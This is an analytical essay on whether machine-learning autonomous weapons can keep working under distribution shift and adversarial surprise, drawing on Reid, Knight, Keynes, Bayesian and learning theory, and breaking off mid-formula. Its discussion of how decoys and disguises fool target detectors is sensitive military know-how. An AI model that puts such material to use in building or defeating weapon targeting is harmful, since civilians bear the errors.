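# Autonomous weapons in unforeseeable conditions: can machine learning keep working in war?

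## What a learning weapon does, and two kinds of uncertainty

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Newer designs tend to recognise targets by machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a task from many examples instead of having engineers write them. Those examples come from the past or from simulation. War produces situations that the examples don't include, some by accident and some because an enemy deliberately created them. The Australian defence scientist Darryn Reid argued in *An Autonomy Interrogative* (2018) that methods which treat all uncertainty as measurable chance will fail in such conditions. Judging that claim requires knowing which parts of the weapon are derived from data and how well a good test score predicts performance in war.

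### Who picks the target

The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. Others use the term differently, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) pointed out. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, find the term applied to drones, ground vehicles, robot soldiers and even computer viruses, and they regard weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. The American wording may change too, since a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Still, the 2023 definition has the merit of depending only on who picks the target.

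The operator of a remotely controlled drone steers it from elsewhere by a video link, finds a target and fires. At most, the drone may hold its altitude or follow a route by itself. With terminal guidance, the operator still chooses the target, but the munition steers itself in the last stretch of flight. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can circle before it strikes), worked this way. According to Just Security, a pilot mostly flew them up to the final dive, but they could chase a chosen target after the radio link had dropped. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this kind of weapon semi-autonomous.

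An operator may also point a semi-autonomous weapon at a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator instead sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon chooses the targets, which makes it autonomous. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether any person has chosen those targets, and the enemy's movement has arguably turned the swarm into an autonomous weapon with no change to its software.

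A weapon may also be capable of more than it is permitted to do. The American company Anduril describes its Altius drones as able to recognise and track targets and to coordinate attacks, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call. A weapon can also be autonomous without modern machine learning. Israel's Harpy, which could already find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The difficulty Reid raised concerns weapons that combine autonomy with modern machine learning.

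### One mission

The law professor Charles Trumbull describes a hypothetical drone in the Lieber Institute article *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The drone circles over a set area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into the vehicle and explodes. The account below fills in the steps of this example in simplified form, and real systems divide the work differently.

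A person decides to launch. At that point a commander also fixes the operating limits: the type of target, the area, how long the drone may search, perhaps places it must keep away from. The learned parts are already on board and, in the simplest case, frozen, because their training ended before the mission. (Some designs might go on learning after activation. That adds a further layer of uncertainty, since the weapon's behaviour could then change with no human input.)

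The drone navigates mostly by rules that programmers can write in advance. It follows a route, stays inside a boundary and breaks off when its time runs out. A learned component may help locate the drone, for instance by matching camera images to a map when satellite signals fail. Nobody on the ground needs to do anything at this stage.

Machine learning matters most in detection. The sensors record light, heat, sound or radio emissions, and a model trained on examples scores how closely the recording resembles an armoured vehicle. People set a threshold beforehand, and any score above it counts as a detection. A lower threshold makes the drone miss fewer armoured vehicles but mistake more other things for them, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect.

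The weapon chooses a target by combining that yes or no with fixed rules about priority and exclusion, such as attacking the nearest vehicle and ignoring anything close to a school. At this point a semi-autonomous weapon would wait for a person's approval, while an autonomous one goes ahead without it. During the attack, a learned tracker may keep the vehicle in view while ordinary control rules steer the dive. A supervisor can still call off the attack if the radio link holds and the design allows it.

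People therefore make most of their choices at the start. The operator knows what type of thing the drone will attack and roughly where, but often not which object or when. In some cases, according to the Lieber Institute article, the operator also doesn't know why. A mistake in detection carries through the later steps, because the rules there use the label without checking it. For example, if the rule is to attack the nearest armoured vehicle and the model has labelled a nearby bus as one, the drone can attack the bus without breaking the rule.

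### What a test score measures

To train the detector, engineers gather pictures and label each one as an armoured vehicle, lorry, bus or empty road. The model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it a picture, compares the output with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. A large model can match its training pictures almost perfectly and still be useless on any others, much as a student can memorise last year's exam answers. Engineers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training and measure the model's error on them. They use the word "generalisation" for good performance on cases outside the training data.

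The held-out pictures usually come from the same collection as the rest. Each one is new to the model, but as a set they have the same distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs. The test result is an average over that distribution:

average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here each p is the share of one kind of situation, and each e is the model's error rate on that kind.

A model's average error depends on the mix of objects it classifies, even if its accuracy on each kind stays the same. In the Lieber Institute example, tests show that the drone identifies armoured vehicles correctly 99 percent of the time and mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Suppose the test contained 900 armoured vehicles and 100 buses. The model then makes 9 errors on the vehicles and 10 on the buses, for an average error of 1.9 percent. Now suppose that drones of this type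 search a town with 100 armoured vehicles and 900 buses. The average error rises to 9.1 percent. Worse, 90 of the 189 objects the model marks for attack are buses, compared with 10 of 901 in the test.

This is the mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Only the proportions changed, so anyone who learns the new ones can redo the calculation. In the harsher form, the error rates change too. If the enemy hangs netting over the vehicles, or snow falls, the 99 percent figure describes vehicles that looked different. The Lieber Institute article acknowledges that a weapon trained on synthetic data may perform "slightly differently" in a new environment. The word "slightly" is optimistic, because a detector's design doesn't determine how much its performance will drop, and the drop can only be found by measuring it.

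As conditions change, a system's performance can decline gradually or collapse. Engineers call a system brittle if it fails abruptly once conditions leave the range it was built for. Hand-written rules are prone to this. For example, a rule keyed to one radar frequency stops working when the enemy changes frequency. Learned models can be brittle too.

The formula also gives a share of zero to any kind of situation that never appears among the held-out pictures, so that situation adds nothing to the average, however badly the model would handle it.

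### Risk, uncertainty and the missing outcome

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of what people can and cannot measure about the future. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but can tell roughly how many will among thousands of similar houses, and so can treat the losses as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group of decisions to count, and will have to estimate the outcome, and perhaps the reliability of that estimate, without statistics.

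Knight also divided measurable probabilities into those that follow from the nature of a thing, such as the chance of throwing a six with a die, and those that come from counting past cases, such as the chance of a fire. For the second kind, he insisted, confidence that past proportions will hold in future still rests on a judgement made before any counting. A model's error rate on held-out pictures is also a count, taken from one collection, and applying it to next month's battlefield requires an assumption that further testing on the same collection cannot check. Knight did not think the border between risk and uncertainty was sharp, and wrote of "all gradations" between a uniform group of hazards and a wholly unique judgement.

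Stochastic risk is uncertainty in which we know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. Under fundamental uncertainty, nobody can know the probabilities in advance, or even all the possible outcomes.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) ranked things by how uncertain they were. In his sense, roulette was not uncertain at all, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. At the far end he put the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which "we simply do not know". *Risk and uncertainty* (Dow, 2019), an account of Keynes's thought, gives one reason why. Someone who does not know the range of possible outcomes cannot assign a numerical probability to any one of them. The probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, so if some outcomes are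 missing from the list, an unknown share of the total belongs to them, and the figures for the listed outcomes are unreliable too.

Reid takes this as a deeper claim than Knight's. He reads Knight's decision-maker as lacking information, and Keynes's as facing questions that have no answer in advance. Dow gives some reason to be cautious about this contrast. She says the two men agreed about numerical probability, and that Keynes added a middle ground in which people can judge one outcome more likely than another without a number for either. She describes Knight's view as a simple either-or, which is a little unfair given his gradations. Either way, a calculation can fail because it lacks a probability or because it lacks an outcome, and the armoured-vehicle drone can face both problems.

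If a drone's sensor is known to misidentify one bus in ten, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty buses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. That is a terrible number, but a commander can act on it. The Lieber Institute article suggests flying at night, when a bus is unlikely to have children in it, and keeping the drone 500 feet away from schools. Ordinary planning can handle this kind of uncertainty, called stochastic risk, but both precautions depend on someone having thought of school buses beforehand.

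The next case is a known threat whose frequency is unknown. Suppose the enemy has inflatable decoy tanks. Engineers can test the drone on some of them and might find that it attacks 40 percent, compared with an error rate of 1 percent on everything else. If decoys make up a share q of what the drone meets, its average error rate is 1 percent × (1 − q) + 40 percent × q, which could be anything from 1 to 40 percent. Planners cannot work out q from past counts, because the enemy sets it and has good reason to raise it after learning that decoys work. They can therefore calculate the range and the worst case, but not the average error rate to expect.

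The last case is a tactic that nobody has yet invented. It has no q and no error rate, because engineers cannot obtain the tactic and test the drone against it. The drone may still work, since the new tactic may not affect the features the model uses to recognise a tank, but there is no measured figure for how likely that is. People can put a subjective number on anything, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued against Keynes, but such a number reflects how confident someone feels.

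### What it would mean to keep operating

Whether a weapon copes with such a surprise depends on the standard applied. The most demanding standard is that it complete the mission, finding and hitting the right target although conditions have changed. A weaker one is that it degrade safely, so that in smoke a drone may find fewer tanks but does not start attacking buses. A third requires only that the system detect the problem and stop, either by breaking off the attack or by referring back to a person. A drone that breaks off its attack in fog meets the third standard but not the first, so people applying different standards can disagree about whether it worked.

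The U.S. Department of Defense counts "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. It requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits to end the attack or get further input from an operator. It also states that keeping failures to a minimum does not mean never engaging targets, which rules out a weapon that avoids failure by always stopping. Such a weapon would be useless. Stopping can also endanger people, because a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship leaves the crew exposed if it switches itself off.

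A drone can stop because it reaches a preset limit or because it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar. A time limit ends the search whatever has gone wrong, even if nobody foresaw the cause. A geographic boundary works nearly as well, provided the drone reads its own position correctly. Recognising an unfamiliar situation is much harder, because it takes a signal that separates unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, and engineers can tune and test that signal only on unfamiliar situations they thought of.

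Reid asks for something close to safe degradation. He measures success by extended survival more than by maximum reward, and he uses "plasticity" to mean the ability to cope, within acceptable limits, with states that nobody predicted or could have predicted. His claim can then be checked against evidence. If a weapon's detector learned from one distribution and the war moves to another in ways nobody could list beforehand, can the weapon still complete its mission or, failing that, degrade safely or at least recognise the problem and stop? Could anyone find out which it would do before sending it?

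## The argument that methods built on chance must fail in war

Reid bases his case largely on economics. He treats an autonomous machine as an economic agent that must divide limited fuel, ammunition and time among possible actions without knowing how they will turn out. Companies already run machines without direct human control, but he points out that they do so under tightly managed conditions, which armed forces seldom have. He argues that war is unpredictable because the two sides react to each other, and that probability cannot capture this kind of unpredictability. A machine that relies on probability may therefore do well for a long time and then fail disastrously.

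### An enemy who reads the forecast

Reid's 2016 talk, *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, began with the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz thought that "the very nature of interaction is bound to make it unpredictable". He also described friction, in which small difficulties such as a lost wagon wheel, a muddy road or a late order pile up until even simple things become hard. Friction alone need not defeat statistical methods, since a planner can count how often wheels break and bring spares. An enemy is harder to plan for because they can find out what the planner expects and do something else.

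Reid calls prediction a paradox of self-reference because whoever forecasts a battle also takes part in it, so the forecast can change the event. Suppose an enemy supply convoy takes either a north road or a south road each night, and a program predicts which from the record of past nights, so that drones can wait there. If the convoy's commander gets a copy of the program, he can run it every evening and take the other road. The program will then be wrong every night. A longer record won't help, because the commander can feed the same record into the copy.

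The trick works only against a fixed program whose output the enemy can predict. If the drone operators toss a coin each night to choose a road, they will catch the convoy about half the time whatever its commander does. When both sides toss coins, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Reid regards equilibria as merely a convention about which beliefs count as rational. He cites an economic model in which a policy-maker's success depends on whether the public anticipates the policy, and equally defensible theories support different policies.

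A more practical weakness is that the coin protects the operators only while there are two roads. If the enemy cuts a track through the forest, the drones may never see the convoy again.

### A probability for everything on the list

Bayesian methods represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Reid splits the approach into three postulates. An agent should have a probability for every relevant possibility. It should revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule. And it should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bayes' rule is

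P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence E is available (the "prior"), P(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Reid reports criticism of all three postulates, but much of it concerns human behaviour. Psychologists have found that people don't revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and economists have known since the 1950s that people often don't maximise expected utility. These findings don't show that a machine would do badly by following the rules.

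His objection to the first postulate is the serious one. No agent has the time or resources to list every relevant possibility, and Bayes' rule has no step for adding new ones. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

A missing hypothesis also distorts the probabilities of the others. Suppose a drone's software allows for only two kinds of vehicle on a road, tanks with a prior of 60 percent and lorries with a prior of 40 percent. The sensors record something hot, tank-shaped and oddly quiet. Tanks produce such a reading 2 percent of the time and lorries 0.1 percent. Bayes' rule gives 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.0004), so the software reports a tank with a probability of about 97 percent. The object is actually a farm tractor under a sheet-metal shell with a stove inside. The probability of a tank is high because the two probabilities must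 add up to one and a tank fits the reading better than a lorry does, although neither fits it well.

The overall probability of the reading, P(E), was only 1.24 percent, which is a warning sign. An engineer could program the drone to break off whenever P(E) falls too low. But ordinary tanks occasionally produce odd readings too, so the drone would sometimes break off unnecessarily. Many classifiers also never calculate P(E).

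### "None of the above"

Philosophers can reply by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, worked out how to use one. A new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the old hypotheses stay in the same proportions.

In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. That result is 3.2 million times more likely in a careless kitchen than in a careful one, so an inspector with only these two hypotheses would be nearly certain that the kitchen is careless. But even in a careless kitchen, the chance of five positives is only about 1 in 3,000. She begins to suspect that the test strips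 are contaminated, which would explain all five results. A catch-all hypothesis allows for that possibility.

The catch-all, "none of the above", doesn't specify what the object is, so nobody can work out how likely a given reading would be if it were true. Suppose the drone's designers give it a prior of 1 percent and scale the other two priors down to match. If they assume that an unlisted object would produce the odd reading 1 percent of the time, the catch-all ends up at 0.8 percent and the tank at 96 percent. If they assume that it would always produce that reading, the catch-all ends up at 45 percent and the tank at 53 percent. The decision to attack could depend on a figure that the designers made up. Wenmackers and Romeijn recognise this problem and use sets of probabilities for the catch-all instead of a single one, which avoids false precision but may leave the drone without a definite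 answer.

Their framework also fixes the possible observations in advance, so it covers unlisted explanations better than unlisted events. The inspector can invent a new explanation for a positive test, but the framework has no way to represent a strip that turns purple.

In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will eventually make predictions that agree with it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, proved that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee. If someone keeps proposing false hypotheses that fit all the old data perfectly, the agent may keep adopting them for ever. Sterkenburg and de Heide restored a form of the guarantee by limiting how much old evidence can count in favour of a new hypothesis.

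Economists have addressed the unlisted events more directly. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models decision-makers whose list of possibilities grows. In one of its examples, Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of.

Karni and Vierø define a state of the world by what would follow from each available action. A commander who can attack or wait, and who thinks the enemy column will either stop or get through, faces four states. If the enemy learns to take control of drones and turn them round, a third consequence becomes possible and the number of states rises to nine. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old states keep their relative likelihoods. Two states with probabilities of 40 and 20 percent might drop to 36 and 18, or to 20 and 10, but the first remains twice as likely as the second.

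The rule doesn't determine which of those pairs is right, because the theory doesn't give the probability of the new states. Karni and Vierø answer that standard Bayesian theory doesn't explain where its priors come from either. Their reply is fair, but it won't satisfy Reid, who objects to that same gap in the standard theory.

Even the fixed proportions are open to doubt, since a discovery can show that something people thought possible is impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the model to allow for this. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, found that even the original model allows preferences among the available actions to reverse arbitrarily once new consequences appear. The theory would allow a commander who preferred attacking to waiting to keep that preference or reverse it.

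So Bayesians can describe how to revise beliefs sensibly after a surprise, but their methods are much less useful to a drone before anyone has recognised the tractor.

### What coin tossing shows about ergodicity

Reid expresses the missing list mathematically using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all its possible states. Reid describes ergodicity as the exact condition under which collecting more data provides more information. Following the economist Paul Davidson, he identifies Keynes's deep uncertainty with non-ergodic processes. He associates Knight's uncertainty with ergodic processes, where it concerns events too rare for anyone to have counted.

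As examples of non-ergodic systems, Reid named K-systems and Bernoulli systems in his talk. This is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) sets out the standard classification, which has five nested classes:

Bernoulli ⊂ Kolmogorov ⊂ strong mixing ⊂ weak mixing ⊂ ergodic

The symbol ⊂ means that every member of the class on the left also belongs to the class on the right. Every Bernoulli system is therefore a K-system (a member of the Kolmogorov class), every K-system is mixing, and every mixing system is ergodic. A footnote in Reid's chapter reverses the first relation, wrongly counting all K-systems as Bernoulli.

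The classes differ in how much the past helps predict the future. In a system that is only ergodic, past and future can remain closely linked forever, provided the links cancel out on average. Under strong mixing, any single past event becomes irrelevant as time goes on. In a K-system, the entire remote past becomes irrelevant. In a Bernoulli system, even the previous step doesn't help predict the next one if the states are divided suitably. Reid is therefore right that Bernoulli systems are the least predictable of the five.

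A fair coin shows why they are still ergodic. Nobody can predict the next toss, even knowing every earlier one, but the share of heads approaches one half as the tosses accumulate. After 10,000 tosses, it will be within one percentage point of one half about 95 percent of the time, and more tosses will narrow the margin. So more data does give more information even at the most unpredictable level of the hierarchy, and insurers can make a living from events like these.

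The slip affects Reid's proposed formal test for machines that can cope with the unforeseen. He suggests putting a machine in a K-system and seeing whether it survives for longer than lucky runs could explain. He admits that he has not worked out how to define survival. But the insurer would also pass, with only a premium set from past averages and enough money in reserve, so the test would reward the ordinary statistics that Reid wants to replace.

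A process can also be learnable without being ergodic. Imagine a bag with two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. If you draw one and keep tossing it, the long-run share of heads will be 90 or 10 percent, while the average over both coins is 50 percent, so the process is not ergodic. A few dozen tosses will still show which coin you drew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-ergodic systems usually contain regions within which they behave ergodically, and some of those regions are even Bernoulli.

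Ten thousand tosses of a coin are a poor guide to the next toss if somebody swaps the coin during the game. They are a worse guide if that person watches the bets first, or replaces the coin with an object that has a third side. None of the five classes describes such a game, because each assumes a fixed set of states and a fixed law of motion. Reid partly acknowledged this when he remarked that even K-systems and Bernoulli systems assume a complete set of possible outcomes, which the real world doesn't supply.

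His argument still holds in plainer terms than "non-ergodic". In war, conditions change after the training data is collected, outcomes occur that nobody listed in advance, and opponents react. All three are problems for a weapon trained on last year's images, regardless of how K-systems are classified.

### Long calm, then collapse

Reid expects methods that assume measurable risk to fail suddenly, after seeming to work for a long time. His main example is the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Financial firms had used precise risk models whose builders assumed that every relevant risk was measurable. Small errors accumulated while confidence in the models stayed high. When investors realised all at once that the assumption was wrong, they rushed to sell everything except the safest assets, and the markets collapsed.

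In the talk, Reid labelled the general version of this claim a conjecture, but the chapter states it as fact, without a proof. The chapter's one piece of mathematics is that even a perfectly random sequence contains stretches that look regular, whose length grows as the logarithm of the sequence's length. That is true, but the stretches are short. In a million coin tosses, the longest run of heads is typically about 20, and doubling that takes about a trillion tosses. Runs this short can't explain years of calm in financial markets.

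A mismatch also doesn't always end in collapse. In the earlier armoured-vehicle example, the average error rose linearly with the share of school buses. A sudden failure needs some further mechanism. In 2008, many firms had made the same assumption and all reacted to its failure at the same time.

Weapons could have a similar weakness. If an army gives thousands of drones the same detector, an enemy who finds one disguise that works can use it against all of them at once, even if the detector had performed well for months. A test of drones whose errors are unrelated would not reveal this. The danger is plausible, but it comes from copying one model many times and from an opponent who waits for the right moment. Reid's mathematics covers neither.

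### Does logic forbid prediction?

Reid also traces uncertainty to the limits of mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a program can list them, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. A few years later Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Reid attributes both results to hidden self-reference. Since people in a war or a market also make predictions about a system that includes them, he concludes that they cannot answer some questions about its future.

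The theorems don't support that conclusion, though the analogy is suggestive. Turing showed that no single method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but people can easily determine this for many programs. A drone with a working twenty-minute timer will end its search after twenty minutes, and its designers can know this without solving Turing's problem. Reid describes that problem as a paradox in disguise, but each program either stops or doesn't, and a contradiction appears only if one assumes that a universal method exists.

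A related argument treats prediction as compression. In Reid's sense, predicting a sequence means finding a program shorter than the sequence that reproduces it, and there are too few short programs for every sequence to have one. Counting shows that, among all sequences of a given number of binary digits, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. Almost every possible history is therefore incompressible, and nobody can foresee it in full detail.

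But a commander rarely needs full detail. The results of tossing a fair coin are almost always incompressible, yet the share of heads is still one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites A. A. Brudno's theorem that, in a K-system, the complexity of almost every trajectory equals a standard measure of the system's randomness. We should therefore expect incompressible histories from systems whose averages people can learn. Reid wanted a formal counterpart to Keynes's deepest uncertainty, but he arrived at something close to roulette, which Keynes didn't consider uncertain.

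If these theorems did rule out coping with war, they would also rule it out for soldiers, since Reid holds that no realisable system can escape them. He doesn't draw that conclusion. In a footnote Reid insists that people and organisations have always managed to operate in such conditions, and that this refutes anyone who thinks artificial intelligence research shouldn't bother to try. His target is therefore a class of methods, those that assume the uncertainty is measurable, and he leaves the way open for machines that work differently. (Whether human judgement really does better in combat is a separate question.)

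Reid's evidence that present methods fail is weak, however. He offered no measurements and relied on the absence of genuinely autonomous systems from military service, which he called circumstantial evidence. In the talk, he put the number of deployable systems "worthy of the title" at exactly zero, but he reserves the title for machines that can cope with the unforeseen. By the American definition, Israel's Harpy arguably counted as autonomous decades earlier. Because Reid's count excludes such weapons by definition, it can't show why armies lack the systems he would call autonomous.

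### Hedge first, then bet

Reid called the missing ability "plasticity" because a machine that copes with the unforeseen will have to change itself as conditions change. It has nothing to do with how advanced the sensors or algorithms are. In the talk, Reid conceded that no computer could handle unpredictable events in general, but he thought the more modest ability to handle events that nobody had in fact predicted was computable and would be enough in practice.

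Reid would change the machine's objective, because he thinks survival has to come first when the odds are unknown. Even when the odds are known exactly, a tactic with a high average success rate can make long-term survival unlikely. If a tactic succeeds on 95 percent of missions and each failure destroys the unit, the unit has only a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty independent missions.

He borrows the method from finance, where a "barbell" is a portfolio of very safe and very risky assets with nothing in between. The agent works out which failures it could not recover from and uses most of its resources to avoid them. It places small bets with the rest. Most of these will lose, but the agent can survive every loss, and a few may bring very large gains.

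A commander defending a river crossing with thirty cheap drones might keep twenty-five to protect the position and send five to search unfamiliar ground. The position still holds if all five are lost, and the gain is large if one finds the enemy's headquarters. The commander doesn't have to estimate the chance of finding it. Reid observes that armies already do this when they keep a third of their force in reserve without knowing what it will be for. He also concludes that price is part of a weapon's military value, since a commander can't gamble with a drone that is too expensive to lose.

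In the talk, Reid added that the agent should assume its protection works and its bets will lose, and look only for signs that the protection is failing or a bet is winning. This is sensible advice for anyone with limited attention, because it directs that attention to the observations that would change a decision.

Hedging only partly solves the problem. Reid writes of hedging against disasters that agents "can envisage", and any list of those will also be incomplete. He replies that a machine needs to know only its own weaknesses, and that there is much less to understand about the machine than about its surroundings. This is partly right, since the commander's reserve helps against many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has thought of. But a machine's weaknesses often depend on its surroundings. Engineers may know everything about a drone's camera and still not know that a tractor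 with a stove inside will fool it.

He also judges whether a bet is acceptable by what the agent itself could lose. A commander can accept losing five drones, but if one of them attacks a bus, the passengers bear the loss. Reid discusses such losses to third parties elsewhere in the chapter, where he criticises businesses that profit by shifting them onto others. A barbell for weapons would have to count harm to civilians among the failures to hedge against from the start. Its second half would then be much smaller, because letting drones attack what they find may risk a lot, even though sending them to look around risks little.

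Statistics may also be part of the remedy. Reid wondered on his slides whether each half of the problem might be ergodic even if the whole is not. If so, a machine could learn its own failure rates in the ordinary way, and much of present machine learning would remain usable within a more cautious design.

### A probabilistic tool in a changing world

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) give a similar warning in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. Their argument starts from the machine, which they say works by chance, rather than from Reid's claim that the battlefield isn't a game of chance. They describe a trained model as, in effect, a probability function that returns the most likely output given its training data.

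They illustrate this by fitting a curve through eleven points that lie close to a parabola. Where the points are dense, the curve follows the parabola well. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the curve, and a very flexible one could swing wildly up and down. The curve still gives a value for every position in the gap, with no indication that the value is a guess.

A classifier estimates the probability of each label given the picture, and it can mislabel the disguised tractor with just as little warning.

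Two of their hypothetical military cases show how this could go wrong. In one, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, but the pattern now comes from a civilian supply operation that began after the training data was collected. In the other, a system flags sharp departures from normal behaviour but misses a slow change in movements that would worry an experienced analyst. Neither system has malfunctioned. The first case is dangerous because the pattern's meaning changed while its appearance didn't, so even a perfect measure of how unusual it looked would not have raised an alarm.

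Stadelmann and colleagues blame chance too much. They describe a visual inspection system that classifies 95 percent of image patches correctly and point out that an item with 30 patches then has a 78.5 percent chance of at least one error. That figure assumes the errors are independent, and a factory that knows the risk can plan for it, perhaps by inspecting flagged items twice. A rule with no randomness, like the earlier one keyed to a radar frequency, can fail just as badly. In both of their military cases, the damage comes from a difference between the training data and current conditions.

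They acknowledge that engineers can estimate a model's uncertainty, for example by comparing the outputs of several models, but argue that this can't remove confident mistakes. Most models also stop learning before they are deployed, and the authors knew of no exception. Their remedy is "co-learning", in which soldiers and an AI system train together in realistic exercises, so that the soldiers learn where the system is unreliable and engineers adjust the system to the team. Co-learning is still only a proposal, and they concede that human supervision can fail under time pressure or even make matters worse. Like Reid's barbell, it depends on exercises or planning that reveal the relevant weakness before the enemy does.

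### What a proof can settle

This kind of theory is most useful for ruling out guarantees. The convoy example proves, without any data, that no fixed forecasting program can succeed against every possible enemy. If a manufacturer promised that a drone would work in all conditions because it had passed a large enough test, this proof would be enough to reject the promise.

For every method there is some environment in which it fails, but it doesn't follow that every method fails in war. Whether that is true depends on facts about particular wars, such as how quickly the enemy learns what the drones respond to and how far past patterns still hold.

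Some of the patterns a model learns in training usually still hold in war. A tank crew can change the paint in an afternoon and hang up netting in less, but the tank will still weigh tens of tonnes and its engine will still give off heat. A detector that relies on paint is easy to defeat, while one that relies on weight or heat forces the enemy to spend more on deception. Engineers can't use a theorem about uncertainty to find out which of these a trained model relies on. They have to change the paint and see whether the model still detects the tank.

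## What learning theory guarantees when conditions change

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that works out how well a model trained on some examples will do on others. It guarantees that the error will stay below a certain figure if the data satisfy a certain assumption. At one extreme, theorists assume that future data will have exactly the same distribution as the training data, and at the other they assume nothing about the future. Reid's objection to treating uncertainty as measurable chance is strong against the first approach but much weaker against the second. However, weaker assumptions also tend to give guarantees that are less useful to someone launching a weapon.

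### One distribution

Standard theory assumes that the training examples and all later cases come independently from one distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, place this assumption at the core of much of machine learning and add that it rarely holds in practice. If it does hold, a test on n held-out pictures gives the following guarantee:

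|true error − test error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The true error is the error rate over the whole distribution, and δ is the maximum probability that the inequality fails because the sample is unrepresentative. With 10,000 test pictures and a δ of 5 percent, the right-hand side is about 1.4 percentage points. If a detector errs on 3.8 percent of those pictures, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true error is between about 2.4 and 5.2 percent.

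This formula doesn't work for the training pictures, because training selects a model that happens to fit them, so theorists also have to allow for how flexible the model is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that models of a given kind can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) state in *Beyond Perturbations* that if some model of the chosen kind makes no mistakes, a model that fits n training examples perfectly will have a true error of roughly d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as many examples then cut the error about tenfold.

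War breaks both parts of the assumption. A thousand video frames of one tank column on one afternoon are nowhere near a thousand independent examples, so n is smaller than it looks. The change of distribution is worse. Suppose a recogniser errs on 2 percent of open scenes and 20 percent of cluttered ones. If 90 percent of the scenes are open, its error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If the fighting moves into towns and only 30 percent are open, its error is

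0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%

The second figure is far outside the range of 2.4 to 5.2 percent. That range was calculated correctly, but it applies only to the first mix.

Now suppose that a fifth of the scenes are of a wholly new kind and the rest keep the 30/70 mix. The tests provide no error rate for the new kind, so it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The total error is then somewhere between

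0.8 × 14.6% + 0.2 × 0% = 11.7% and 0.8 × 14.6% + 0.2 × 100% = 31.7%

The 20-point gap equals the share of new scenes, and further testing on open and cluttered scenes won't narrow it. The calculation also assumes that planners know this share, which they seldom would.

### The distance between two distributions

Suppose engineers have plenty of labelled pictures from one setting, the source, and want to use the model in another, the target, where they have few labels or none. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this problem, and many later methods build on their bound, which *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives as

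ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

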